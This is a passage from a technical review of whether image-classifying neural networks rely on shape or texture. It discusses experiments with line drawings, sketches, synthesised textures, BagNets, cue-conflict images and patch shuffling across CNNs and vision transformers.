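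Lines also cover very little of the picture. In an image 224 pixels wide, a disc 150 pixels across covers about 17,700 pixels, while its outline, drawn two pixels wide, covers about 940. Wolff and Wolff found that a network's preference between cues depended on how many pixels each occupied. If the same holds for a cue on its own, an outline is a much weaker signal than a silhouette, and the white area around and inside it counts for more. The many "envelope" answers are consistent with this explanation.

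Unlike silhouettes, edge maps include lines inside the object's outline, and these may hurt recognition more than they help if a network cannot tell them from the outline. This would explain the poor results on edge maps, but none of these experiments tested it directly, for instance by deleting the inner lines from the same edge maps.

### Photographs, drawings and sketches in one network

Singer and colleagues used their 42 objects, half natural and half man-made, to find out where in a network the difficulty with drawings begins. They tested three versions of VGG-16. The first was trained only on ImageNet photographs. The second was trained on "stylised" photographs, which style transfer had repainted in the manner of randomly chosen paintings so that texture no longer predicted the label. The researchers made the third themselves by training the first further on drawings. An answer counted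 as correct if it named the category or a narrower kind, such as any breed for "dog".

| Pictures | People | VGG-16, photographs | VGG-16, stylised photographs | VGG-16, photographs then drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97% | 79% | 79% | 86% |
| Drawings | 96% | 14% | 50% | 79% |
| Sketches | 90% | 2% | 14% | 21% |

With 42 pictures of each kind, each picture accounts for 2.4 percentage points of accuracy. The network trained only on photographs correctly identified six drawings and one sketch. The differences among the three networks are small enough to be chance on sketches but not on drawings.

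The researchers then compared how the photograph-trained network represented the three kinds of picture at seven points between input and output. At each point, they took the network's internal activity for every object and computed a distance for every pair of objects:

distance = 1 − r

Here r is the correlation between the two patterns of activity. The 42 objects form 861 pairs, which gives a list of 861 distances each for the photographs, the drawings and the sketches. If the photographed dog is closer to the photographed cat than to the photographed hammer, and the same is true of the drawn versions, the lists agree on that comparison. This method, called representational similarity analysis, compares relations between objects, so it works even if drawings as a group produce quite different activity from photographs.

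The lists for photographs and drawings agreed very little in the raw pixels. Their agreement rose steadily through the first four of the network's five blocks of filters, then fell sharply toward the output. Agreement between photographs and sketches rose and fell in the same way but at a lower level, and was close to zero by the last layer measured. Drawings and sketches stayed similar to each other to the end.

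When the researchers ran the same analysis on a VGG-16 with random weights, the agreement also rose, so the rise alone is not evidence that the trained network had learned about shape. In the untrained network, the agreement did not fall again in the late layers. Some of the resemblance between photographs and drawings therefore comes from the network's design. Training increased the resemblance in the early layers and reduced it in the late ones, which decide the label.

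The late layers still held some information about the drawings. A simple classifier trained on their activity could separate natural from man-made objects better than chance, for both drawings and sketches. A classifier trained on photographs failed on both, but one trained on drawings also worked on sketches. So the late layers represented drawings in a different format from photographs, and the network's final step from activity to label works only for the photograph format.

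Singer and colleagues also compared the network with human judgements. They showed 742 people sets of three objects, asked them to pick the odd one out, and used the answers to estimate how similar the objects seemed to people. The network's late layers matched these similarities best for photographs, but also matched them better than chance for drawings and sketches.

This is weaker evidence for knowledge of global shape than it might seem. Man-made objects have more straight lines and regular curves than animals and plants do, so a classifier could separate the two groups by local contour alone. The human similarity judgements probably partly reflect the same distinction.

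### Missing shape knowledge or unfamiliar pictures?

The failures on line drawings could mean that CNNs never learned much about shape, or that they learned it in a form that works only on photographs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a system could process shape and still fail on outlines, since outlines rarely occur in nature.

Further training on drawings gives the best evidence that networks misclassify them because they are unfamiliar. Singer and colleagues froze the first four blocks of VGG-16, which had been trained on photographs, and retrained only the later layers on ImageNet-Sketch. This set has about 51,000 drawings, roughly 50 for each of the 1,000 labels, whereas the original training set had more than a million photographs. Accuracy on drawings rose from 14 to 79 percent, matching the original network's accuracy on photographs. The early features were already good enough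 for drawings, but the later layers had not learned to connect them to the labels.

But this doesn't show that the retrained network uses global shape. VGG-19 recognised silhouettes with their parts rearranged, so local contour can be enough to name an object, and detailed drawings have a lot of local contour. A network trained on fifty drawings of a violin may learn what the scroll looks like in ink rather than the violin's overall shape. One test would be to show the retrained network and people the same drawings with their parts rearranged and compare their scores.

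The sketch results are harder to explain by unfamiliarity. Sketches alter local contours and leave out detail, yet people named 90 percent of them, while the retrained network named 21 percent. A network that relies on the exact form of small contour pieces should fail this way. Singer and colleagues raise the possibility that recognizing sketches requires some global shape processing that standard CNNs lack. They also point out that ImageNet-Sketch consists mostly of detailed drawings, so sparse sketches were still unfamiliar to the network, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

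After stylised training, accuracy on drawings rose from 14 to 50 percent, and the late layers represented photographs and drawings more similarly. Singer and colleagues conclude that reliance on texture was part of the reason for the low accuracy on drawings. That is plausible, but a network trained on dogs in the style of thousands of paintings has also seen a much wider range of surfaces, and might do better on any unusual picture.

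Models' unfamiliarity with drawings now seems to explain most of their difficulty with detailed ones, but whether it also explains their difficulty with sparse sketches is an open question. Sketches that vary in detail by known amounts would help answer it. *SEVA* (2023) provides such a set, and argues that researchers should compare models with the detailed pattern of human responses as well as with the right answers. If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, adding sparse sketches to the training set should close most of the gap at every level of detail.

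### Larger training sets and newer models

The 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues included sketches and edge maps, which were among the five of its 17 image sets on which people were still generally more accurate than the models. Models trained on far more images narrowed the gap. Some of these were standard CNNs trained on 940 million images, so the design of CNNs does not seem to prevent them from learning to recognise sketches.

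Their mistakes also became more human-like. On the five sets, which also include silhouettes, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. Among sketches, the pictures that were hard for CLIP and the CNNs trained on 940 million images matched those hard for people more closely than those hard for standard models. Geirhos and colleagues had not found this in any earlier model.

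It is hard to say how much of this improvement reflects a better grasp of shape, because very large training sets probably include drawings. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the line between familiar and unfamiliar pictures is blurry for networks trained on very large private collections. They ruled out better labels as the source of CLIP's advantage by having CLIP relabel the ImageNet photographs and training an ordinary ResNet-50 on the result, which was no more robust than the usual one. The improvement could still come from the training pictures, the network's design or the training method. If drawings in the training data are responsible, then training on web images does much the same as retraining VGG-16 did, on a larger scale.

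Biscione and colleagues altered pictures in several ways, including turning line drawings into rows of dots or short line segments, which people group into contours without effort. They tested 15 networks, six of them vision transformers and most of the others CNNs, on three sets of altered pictures that included the dotted drawings. Some of the networks had been trained on large collections of captioned web images. People name over 90 percent of the objects in each set. None of the networks came close to that accuracy, even though an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a network's top five.

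Most of these networks score highly on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, so the test was not limited to weak models. Dotted drawings preserve the arrangement of the contour but break up the small continuous pieces that a network could otherwise use. They are also much rarer than ordinary drawings, and a network that has seen millions of cartoons may have seen very few made of dots. A network could therefore fail on them because it relies on those pieces or because it has had little practice with dots. Training one of these networks on dotted drawings of some categories and testing it on dotted drawings of others would help to separate the two explanations. If the network had only lacked practice, it should learn to join dots into contours and recognise the new categories as well.

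## Texture alone: crops, texture fields and small patches

To test whether a network can name a category from texture alone, researchers use pictures that show an object's surface without the object. Examples include elephant skin filling the whole frame, a shelf packed with bottles as "bottle texture", and computer-generated images with the same surface statistics as a photograph. All of these still contain some shape.

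A close crop of skin or fur contains the least shape information. The animal's outline is gone, though wrinkles and a leopard's spots still form small contours. An image crowded with bottles contains much more, because every bottle that isn't hidden behind another still has its complete outline. A network that recognized bottles only by their global shape could still classify the image correctly.

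### The texture images of Geirhos and colleagues

Geirhos and colleagues found most of their 48 texture images by searching the web for a category name plus the word "texture". Five people sorted the images into the 16 categories, and they and the four CNNs recognised almost all of them. People responded as quickly to the textures as to the colour photographs of whole objects.

The networks' score is weak evidence of how well they recognise textures, because an image was included only if all four networks classified it correctly. If each network could recognise only half of the texture pictures on the web, and their errors were unrelated, one candidate in 16 would pass all four. The researchers would have to go through about 770 pictures to find 48, and the networks would still score 100 percent on those 48. The number of rejected candidates would be more informative.

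The researchers did not use people's errors to exclude images, so the human score is better evidence. But images that four networks classify easily are probably clear to people too. For the man-made categories, which are 11 of the 16, the researchers relied on pictures of many objects crowded together, so people were partly recognising small images of whole objects.

### Images synthesised from a network's statistics

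Generating the texture by computer gives more control over what survives. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used VGG-19 for this. Each filter in a layer of the network produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. For every pair of filters i and j, the method multiplies their responses at each position k and adds up the products:

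G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) × F(j, k)

Each entry in a layer's Gram matrix is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two filters' responses. Suppose one filter responds to stripes and another to orange, and their responses at four positions are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 3, 0. The sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Moving the striped orange areas elsewhere changes the order of the products but not their sum. If the orange were only where there are no stripes, the sum would be 0. The matrix therefore shows which features occur together, but not where they occur.

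To make a new texture, the program adjusts the pixels of a random noise image step by step until its Gram matrices match those of the original. Gatys and colleagues got results little better than noise when they matched only the lowest layer, but most textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals once they matched all the layers up to the fourth of the network's five pooling stages.

The researchers also applied the method to an ordinary photograph. The result kept local pieces of the picture but lost their overall arrangement. The pieces grew larger as more layers were matched, because units deeper in the network cover more of the image, so the amount of surviving shape depends on the choice of layers. Some information about position also survives. A small yellow box in the lower left corner of the source images reappeared near the same corner of the synthesised ones, apparently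 because some filters respond mainly at the image's edges.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested VGG-16 on "texturised" photographs of this kind. Its accuracy was 90.1 percent on the originals and 79.4 percent on the texturised versions, a retained accuracy of 0.88. People found the texturised versions much harder to recognise.

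This comparison favours the network, because the method builds the pictures to match statistics that a network of this type computes, not to suit human vision. It is also hard to repeat on other models. Brendel and Bethge report that the synthesis doesn't work with ResNets or DenseNets, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. The result is good evidence that VGG-16 doesn't need the global arrangement of a photograph, but not that this is true of CNNs in general.

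Gatys and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to name ImageNet objects from the Gram matrices alone. Using the last pooling layer, it had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.7 percent of images, against 88.6 percent for the full VGG-19. This does not establish that texture is enough for ImageNet, because the classifier may still have used shape. The Gram matrix discards the position of each feature, but a unit that deep in VGG-19 can draw on an area up to 268 pixels wide, according to figures that Kim and colleagues list. That is wider than the 224-pixel image, so a single feature may already describe the shape of a whole object.

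These statistics also don't closely match what people mean by texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". For each of 12 CNNs, they grouped the images into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices, then measured how much information an image's cluster gave about its human label. A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits, and the best networks reached about 2.7.

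Networks that did well on Brain-Score, the benchmark of similarity to brain activity and behaviour, did no better on this measure. With 12 networks, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The clustering also used no labels, and a classifier trained on the same matrices might recover more of the human classes. The finding is still a reason not to assume that people will see images with matching network statistics as having the same texture.

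### BagNets: classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge left the images intact and changed the network so that it could not use global shape. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which most 3×3 filters are replaced with 1×1 filters, which cover a single position. Each local feature therefore depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

A BagNet labels an image as follows:

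1. It computes 2,048 features for each small patch, without access to the rest of the image.
2. A linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, turns them into a score for each of the 1,000 labels. This score is the patch's evidence for that label.
3. The network averages the evidence for each label over all patches, and the label with the highest average wins.

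Suppose a model classifies an image by averaging the evidence from its patches. If four patches give evidence of 6, 1, 0 and 1 for "flamingo" and 3, 1, 1 and 1 for "stork", the averages are 2 and 1.5, so the answer is "flamingo" whatever order the patches are in. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

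BagNets did surprisingly well on ImageNet. The table shows how often the right label was among the top five guesses in tests by Geirhos and colleagues. The last column gives results for the same designs trained and tested on stylised photographs, in which the texture of a random painting replaces the original texture.

| Network | Patch as share of image area | Ordinary photographs | Stylised photographs |
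|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

(Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the two larger patch sizes are slightly higher, at 80.5 and 87.6 percent.)

A BagNet with 17-pixel patches is about as accurate as AlexNet, so small patches are enough to label most ImageNet photographs, at least by the lenient top-five measure. Kim and colleagues list top-one accuracy of 46 percent for the smallest patches, 64 percent for the largest and 76 percent for ResNet-50. Results on stylised photographs show that small patches suffice because of the texture in ordinary photographs, not because of the labels. When stylising makes texture uninformative, the top-five gap between the 33-pixel BagNet and ResNet-50 grows from 6.5 points to 30.

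Small patches can contain information other than texture, however. Brendel and Bethge looked up which patches gave the most evidence for each label. These showed beaks for flamingos, keys for typewriters, lettering for book jackets, and the place where the suit meets the neck for bridegrooms. The best evidence for a tench, a large fish, was often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A beak is local shape, and fingers are not part of the fish. BagNets show that local information is enough, whether or not it is texture. This is consistent with the view of Burgert and colleagues that local shape explains much of what looks like a preference for texture.

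### Do ordinary networks work like BagNets?

A BagNet can do the task from small patches, but this doesn't show that ResNet-50 does it that way. Similarly, a person could probably learn to identify cars from their wheel nuts, even if they don't normally do so.

Brendel and Bethge covered parts of an image to test whether other networks use a strategy similar to a BagNet's. In a BagNet, the effects of covering parts more than a patch width apart add up. If covering a bicycle's front wheel lowers the evidence for "bicycle" by 3 and covering its saddle lowers it by 2, covering both lowers it by 5. The effects need not add up in a network that relates the wheel to the saddle. They nearly did in VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so in deeper and more accurate networks.

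They also covered the 100 small squares, about 13 percent of the image, that a 33-pixel BagNet had found most informative. The average probability of the leading label was then 0.19 in VGG-16 but 0.39 in ResNet-152. Both networks used these areas, but the deeper one could draw on more evidence from the rest of the image. BagNets thus seem to approximate VGG-16 fairly well and the ResNets less well.

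More recent data from Kim and colleagues support this. They made contour images, with white edges on black, and texture images. They scored each answer by the rank of the correct label, with first place counting 1, second place 1/2 and so on. On contours, the 33-pixel BagNet averaged 0.24 and ResNet-50 averaged 0.56. On textures, the BagNet averaged 0.80 and ResNet-50 averaged 0.57. If ResNet-50 used only what fits in a 33-pixel window, its scores should look more like the BagNet's. It may still rely on parts of objects that are too large for the window, such as a whole head or wheel, rather than on global shape.

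### Can people recognise the texture?

A comparison of texture with shape is hard to interpret if one of them is much easier to recognise. Kim and colleagues tested for this by asking 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of style-transfer images from the cue-conflict set. Another 66 people labelled the researchers' redesigned images, which each show only one cue.

| Images | Shape recognised | Texture recognised |
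|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict set | 78% | 42% |
| Redesigned set | 99% | 87% |

People also disagreed far more about the cue-conflict textures than about anything else in the study. Geirhos and colleagues' participants recognised the 48 original texture pictures almost without error, so the difficulty behind the 42 percent probably arises when style transfer wraps the texture around an unrelated shape. However, the two studies also differed in how they recruited and tested people.

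This changes what the human results on cue-conflict images mean. A person with no preference between shape and texture would answer with whichever cue they recognised, choosing at random if they recognised both. If recognising one cue doesn't affect recognising the other, they would recognise both in 33 percent of images, only the shape in 45 percent and only the texture in 9 percent. Their shape bias would be about 71 percent, or about 56 percent if the cues were as recognisable as the redesigned ones.

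The 95.9 percent that Geirhos and colleagues measured is far above either figure, so people's preference for shape is real. But the neutral point of the original test is probably nearer 70 percent than 50. People still leaned towards shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to pick the texture, perhaps because they often could not tell what the texture was.

CNNs show the opposite imbalance. On the redesigned images, the CNNs in Kim and colleagues' study averaged 63 percent on texture and 46 percent on shape. A set of images balanced for people is therefore not balanced for networks, and researchers who compare people with networks should report how well each recognises texture alone and shape alone.

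The improvement from 42 to 87 percent has more than one cause. To make the new textures, the researchers used a program to locate the object, cut patches only from its interior to exclude the outline, and rearranged them. They also chose new categories, ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry, cheetah and dishrag, and ten with distinctive forms, such as hourglass. The old set included boats and cars, whose metal surfaces look much alike.

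A model's texture score comes from categories such as cheetahs and its shape score from categories such as hourglasses, so the two scores don't show which cue it would use for the same object. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive categories, the effects they expected from training methods that favour shape were no longer statistically significant. Their results may not extend to the many objects whose texture and shape are both ordinary.

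### Newer models on texture images

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested models that answer questions about pictures, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen from 2024 and early 2025. The models saw a textured object and had to pick which of three other pictures showed the same texture on a different object. They did nearly as well as people on pictures of realistic materials in three-dimensional scenes, but much worse than people on flat, abstract patterns. Small networks trained directly on the task did well, so a network can learn it.

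Eppel and colleagues conclude that the models' performance depends on how familiar and abstract the pictures are, as well as on how complex the task is. But matching two patches of rust doesn't require recognizing the material as rust, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models could name an object from its surface.

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested how well 43 classifiers could name pictures after a variant of patch shuffling. They divided each picture into 32 irregular cells and filled every cell with a random piece of the same picture. The models chose among 16 categories and averaged 85 percent accuracy. A ResNet-101 scored 85 percent, a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16) 93 percent and a larger one, EVA02-L, 99 percent, almost the same as on intact photographs.

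CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions, scored 76 percent with a transformer as its image network, down from 97 percent on intact photographs. The drop could come from a greater dependence on shape or from the wording of the answer choices. Heinert and colleagues had CLIP choose the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and a jumble of fur matches that phrase poorly even if the model recognizes fur well.

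The high scores are also not evidence that texture alone is enough for these models, because a typical cell is large enough to hold an eye, a beak or a headlight. Dividing a picture 224 pixels wide into 32 cells gives cells about 40 pixels across on average, larger than the largest BagNet patch.

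## Shuffled patches: recognition when the arrangement is destroyed

BagNets are designed so that they cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. Patch shuffling imposes a similar limit on any network by cutting the photograph into patches and rearranging them, so that a cat's fur, eyes and colours are still present but in the wrong places. The method needs no style transfer or collection of texture images. However, the cuts add artificial edges to the picture, and networks differ greatly in how much these edges affect them.

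### Cutting up a 224-pixel photograph

Most networks in this literature take pictures 224 pixels wide and high. To shuffle one, a program does the following:

1. It divides the picture into equal squares. A 3 by 3 grid gives nine squares about 75 pixels wide, and a 6 by 6 grid gives 36 squares about 37 pixels wide. (Neither 3 nor 6 divides 224 evenly, so the program has to trim or resize the picture slightly.)
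2. It draws a random order for the squares.
3. It pastes each square into its new place without turning it.

Shuffling leaves very few neighbouring squares together. On average, one of the 12 joints between adjacent squares stays intact in the 3 by 3 grid, and one or two of the 60 stay intact in the 6 by 6 grid.

Whether a part of an object survives shuffling intact depends on its size. If the patches are more than 20 pixels wide, a dog's eye 20 pixels across is more likely to stay whole than a car's wheel 40 pixels across, assuming each is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture.

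| Grid | Width of a square | Total length of the cuts | Eye stays whole | Wheel stays whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 75 pixels | 896 pixels | 65% | 32% |
| 6 by 6 | 37 pixels | 2,240 pixels | 26% | never |
| 8 by 8 | 28 pixels | 3,136 pixels | 10% | never |

Burgert and colleagues use the 3 by 3 grid to suppress global shape and the 6 by 6 grid to suppress local shape. The grids separate the two only approximately, since the 3 by 3 grid also cuts through two thirds of the wheels, and the 6 by 6 grid leaves a quarter of the eyes and many short pieces of contour intact.

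Almost every cut also creates a straight edge that was not in the photograph. On a 6 by 6 grid, the cuts together are nearly five times as long as the outline of a disc 150 pixels across, so the picture may contain more false contour than true outline.

Shuffling also mixes the object with its background. Suppose an object fills a 112-pixel square in the middle of the picture. On a 6 by 6 grid it extends into 16 squares, 12 of which also contain background. Before shuffling, three quarters of the sides of these 16 squares touch another square containing part of the object, but afterwards only about 36 percent do. The network then has to pick out the pieces of the object from scattered grass and sky, which is a different problem from working out how the pieces fit together. Shuffling also destroys the layout of the scene, such as sky above and runway below, which can help to identify an aeroplane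 without being part of its shape.

A variant called patch rotation turns each square in place. The dog's head stays at the top and the background stays around the dog, but contours no longer meet at the cuts. Burgert and colleagues measured how much edge structure each method preserves, using 800 ImageNet photographs and a 6 by 6 grid. On a scale where an unaltered photograph scores 1, rotated pictures scored 0.29 and shuffled ones 0.18.

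These scores probably understate how much local shape survives, because they compare edges position by position and count an eye that has moved intact to the opposite corner as lost. Both methods also got the maximum score of 1 for preserving texture, but because the formula caps the score there, it cannot reflect any extra fine detail that the cuts add.

Rotating the patches is a useful control because it makes the same number of cuts as shuffling but keeps the rough arrangement. If a network does equally badly on both, the cause is probably broken contours or false edges rather than the loss of the overall layout. Burgert and colleagues report that their alternative methods gave qualitatively similar patterns across different kinds of image data, which hints that the layout may matter less than the cuts.

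### Token size in vision transformers

A standard vision transformer divides a 224-pixel picture into 14 rows of 14 tokens, each 16 pixels square, and adds a code to every token that marks its position. Shuffling the picture in a 7 by 7 grid moves squares 32 pixels, or two tokens, wide, so every cut falls between tokens. The transformer therefore receives the same 196 tokens, and only their position codes change. Attention relates tokens by their content, so a transformer without position codes would give the shuffled photograph the same label as the original. When the grid lines up with the tokens, the test measures how much the network depends on these codes.

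A 6 by 6 grid makes five cuts in each direction. The middle cut falls on a boundary between tokens, but the other four run through tokens, so 96 of the 196 tokens contain a seam. An 8 by 8 grid puts a seam in 132 of them.

No grid spares a CNN in this way, because its filters slide over the whole picture and straddle every cut. Comparing a ViT with a CNN on a 7 by 7 grid therefore favours the ViT for a reason unrelated to shape. Testing the ViT on the 6 by 6 grid as well would show how much the seams matter. That grid should be easier because its larger squares preserve more of the object, so if the ViT does worse on it, the likely cause is the seams inside its tokens.

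How well the shuffled squares line up with a model's tokens also varies among transformers. An 8 by 8 grid, with 28-pixel squares, cuts through 16-pixel tokens but fits 14-pixel tokens exactly. It also matches the 28-pixel windows within which the Swin transformer's first layer relates tokens to one another. Researchers should therefore report the token size along with the grid size.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, compared three families of transformer with CNNs and concluded that the transformers withstand shuffling better. Their experiments with missing patches suggest why CNNs might do badly on any picture with artificial squares. When they blacked out half of each ImageNet photograph in randomly chosen 16-pixel patches, the small transformer DeiT-S still labelled 70 percent correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size,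 scored 0.1 percent, no better than chance. With 90 percent missing, the larger DeiT-B still scored 37 percent.

Half of every photograph was still visible and in its proper place, and DeiT-S still identified most of the objects, so ResNet-50's failure can't be due to a lack of information. The black squares, or the edges around them, must have disrupted its processing. If square artefacts can reduce a CNN to chance when nothing has been moved, a CNN's low score on shuffled pictures is weak evidence that it was using the arrangement.

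The difference may come from training as much as from design. Naseer and colleagues note that transformers typically learn with heavy data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures). Common forms blank out a rectangle (Cutout) or paste in a rectangle from another photograph (CutMix). A network trained this way has seen many rectangular seams and has learned that they don't predict the label.

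### Results for 43 classifiers

Researchers first used shuffling on CNNs, rearranging the squares at several grid sizes and measuring the fall in accuracy. In one of these studies, Zhang and colleagues (as cited by Heinert and colleagues) tested CNNs after adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes. They used stylised and saturated pictures as well as shuffled ones, and found that adversarial training makes CNNs more shape-biased. The additional tests matter because adversarial training may teach a network to ignore faint patterns and rely on strong edges, which shuffling also creates at the seams.

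Heinert and colleagues tried 8 by 8 shuffling on all 43 of their classifiers while looking for a way to isolate texture. They compared it with the irregular cells they eventually chose and with "diamond" shuffling, which uses squares of about the same size turned 45 degrees. All the networks in the table scored at least 98 percent on the intact photographs, and chance is 6 percent.

| Network | 8 by 8 squares | Diamonds | Irregular cells |
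|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (CNN) | 19% | 7% | 67% |
| VGG-19 (CNN) | 22% | 15% | 77% |
| SENet-154 (CNN) | 31% | 16% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 76% | 7% | 84% |
| ConvNeXt-L (recent CNN) | 92% | 50% | 97% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 91% | 71% | 93% |
| CAFormer-B36 (CNN-transformer hybrid) | 97% | 84% | 98% |

(The paper lists Inception among the transformers and SENet among the hybrids, but both are usually counted as CNNs.)

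Heinert and colleagues rejected the shuffled-squares method because accuracy "polarizes strongly across network architectures". The task is almost trivial for some networks and very hard for others. VGG-19 scored 22 percent, but it strongly prefers texture on cue-conflict images, so a good texture test should give it a higher score.

The irregular cells are easier partly because they have about twice the area of the squares. The diamonds are a better comparison because they are about the same size as the squares. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76 percent on squares to chance on diamonds, although both kinds of picture contain nearly the same amount of intact surface and contour. The difference must come from the direction of the cuts or from something else about the diamond grid, such as the way it wraps around the picture's borders. Cutout and CutMix use upright rectangles, so training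 with them may make a network robust to horizontal and vertical seams but not to diagonal ones. Training the same network with diamond-shaped patches would test this.

The division between networks may also reflect training more than architecture. All four VGG networks scored between 22 and 25 percent on squares, and all five ResNets between 66 and 76 percent. But in experiments by Burgert and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with basic augmentation retained only 28 percent of its accuracy on a coarser 6 by 6 grid, against 62 percent for one trained with a modern recipe. Heinert and colleagues took their networks from a public library of pre-trained models, where the standard ResNet-50 was probably trained with a modern recipe and the VGGs with older ones.

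Heinert and colleagues also trained networks, and the results show the effect of familiarity directly. A ResNet-101 trained on photographs shuffled in 28-pixel squares scored 86 percent on shuffled squares but 66 percent on the larger irregular cells, whose seams were absent from its training images. Another ResNet-101, trained on stylised photographs, scored 88 percent on intact photographs and 3 percent on shuffled squares.

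### People and jumbled pictures

*Abutting Grating Illusion* (Fan and Zeng, 2022) describes a 2014 study in which Borji and Itti jumbled pictures in blocks of varying size, destroying global shape but preserving local shape. Varying the block size can show the scale at which people and networks begin to fail, whereas a single size gives only one point of comparison.

Burgert and colleagues found that on a 6 by 6 grid people kept about three quarters of their accuracy, while the ResNet-50 with basic augmentation kept little more than a quarter. The network may have lost more because it needs longer unbroken pieces of the picture than people do, or because the seams interfere with its recognition. People know what a cut-up picture is and can ignore the cuts, and they can often name an animal from one eye and an ear. These explanations are more plausible than treating the drop in accuracy as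 a simple measure of reliance on shape, which would mean that the network relies on shape much more than people do. That is hard to reconcile with the networks' poor results on silhouettes and line drawings.

When Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of silhouettes, leaving most of the local contour intact, people did far worse than VGG-19. Shuffling a photograph on a regular grid also disrupts arrangement, but the two tests are not interchangeable, because the grid cuts the image wherever its lines fall and preserves all the surface information. People therefore have more information to use in a shuffled photograph than in a rearranged silhouette, while a CNN receives many more false edges.

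### What high and low scores mean

A network that scores high on shuffled pictures can recognize objects without their overall arrangement and without any intact part larger than a square. As with the irregular cells, the score doesn't show that the network uses texture, because a 28-pixel square can still hold an eye or a car's badge. The network may also still use arrangement as one of several cues in ordinary photographs.

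Naseer and colleagues considered whether texture explains the resilience of transformers, since a network that used only texture should still do well when an object's spatial structure is partly lost. They found that transformers had a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images than CNNs of similar size, which suggests that texture is not the explanation.

Low scores are harder to interpret. The ResNet-101 trained on stylised photographs scored 3 percent on shuffled squares because it had learned not to rely on texture, and its shape bias was 83 percent. VGG-19 also scored low, but a preference for shape cannot explain its result, since its shape bias was 12 percent and it recognised 77 percent of the pictures made of irregular cells.

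At least four things could lower a network's score on shuffled pictures:

- It uses the overall arrangement of the object's parts.
- It uses parts larger than a square, such as a whole head, and the cuts go through them.
- The seams add evidence for other labels or produce unusual responses in its filters.
- Pieces of background now surround pieces of the object, or the scene has lost a layout that helped to identify it.

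Only the first two concern the object's shape, and the second concerns local shape if the parts are small. Simple controls could test the others separately. Separating the squares with thin grey strips would add edges without changing the order. Shuffling only the squares that contain no part of the object would measure the effect of the scene. If either change lowers accuracy as much as full shuffling does, the original drop is not good evidence that the network uses shape.

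If two networks use shape equally but only one was trained with Cutout, the other will lose more accuracy on shuffled pictures and look more dependent on shape. Burgert and colleagues list the similarity between Cutout and patch shuffling among the limitations of their results, along with the block-like structures that shuffling produces.

### Shuffling features instead of pixels

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoid the seams between patches by shuffling inside the network. They also wanted to solve a problem in brain research. Researchers had scrambled pictures to find brain areas sensitive to the configuration of objects, but cutting up a picture changes the shape of its parts as well as their arrangement.

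Their method uses two networks. They first trained a "base" CNN to classify pictures, limiting each unit in its last layer to a window of the picture 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, depending on the version. For each position in the picture, this network produces a list of numbers describing what is in the window there. The researchers then froze the base network and trained a second CNN on these lists, leaving them in place in one condition and moving them to new positions in another. Moving a list changes where the second network finds, say, a wheel, but it doesn't cut through the wheel or add an edge to the picture.

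The experiment used three image sets: about 75,000 human sketches of 125 kinds of object, about 37,000 colour photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet. If CNNs only add up local evidence, as BagNets do, adding the second network should help little, and moving the lists should make little difference.

For animal photographs, the second network improved accuracy only slightly, and scrambling the lists at test time had a fairly weak effect. For sketches, the second network improved accuracy a great deal when the base network had small windows, and scrambling the lists reduced accuracy severely. Results on ImageNet fell between the two. The CNNs had therefore learned to use the relative positions of features when the pictures had little texture.

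Several controls support this conclusion. A second network that could not combine information from different positions added little accuracy, so the extra layers alone do not explain the improvement. Widening the network with the smallest windows to match the number of adjustable parameters in the one with the largest did not close the gap between them. Scrambling the lists only among neighbouring positions did much less damage than scrambling them across the whole picture, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance of the lists would have had the same effect.

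Scrambling also affected some ImageNet classes much more than others. For each class that the network recognised reliably, Farahat and colleagues divided its F1 score after scrambling by its score before. (F1 penalises both missed pictures and false alarms.) With 11-pixel windows, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across ImageNet classes, but only from 0.61 to 0.96 across the animal classes. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the least affected, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart among the most. Burgert and colleagues found that a similar group of classes, including zebra, corn, stone wall and spider's web, withstands ordinary patch shuffling unusually well. The two methods have different artefacts, so the agreement suggests that a class's resistance to shuffling comes partly from what its members look like. Average accuracy on shuffled pictures therefore depends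 on which classes a test includes.

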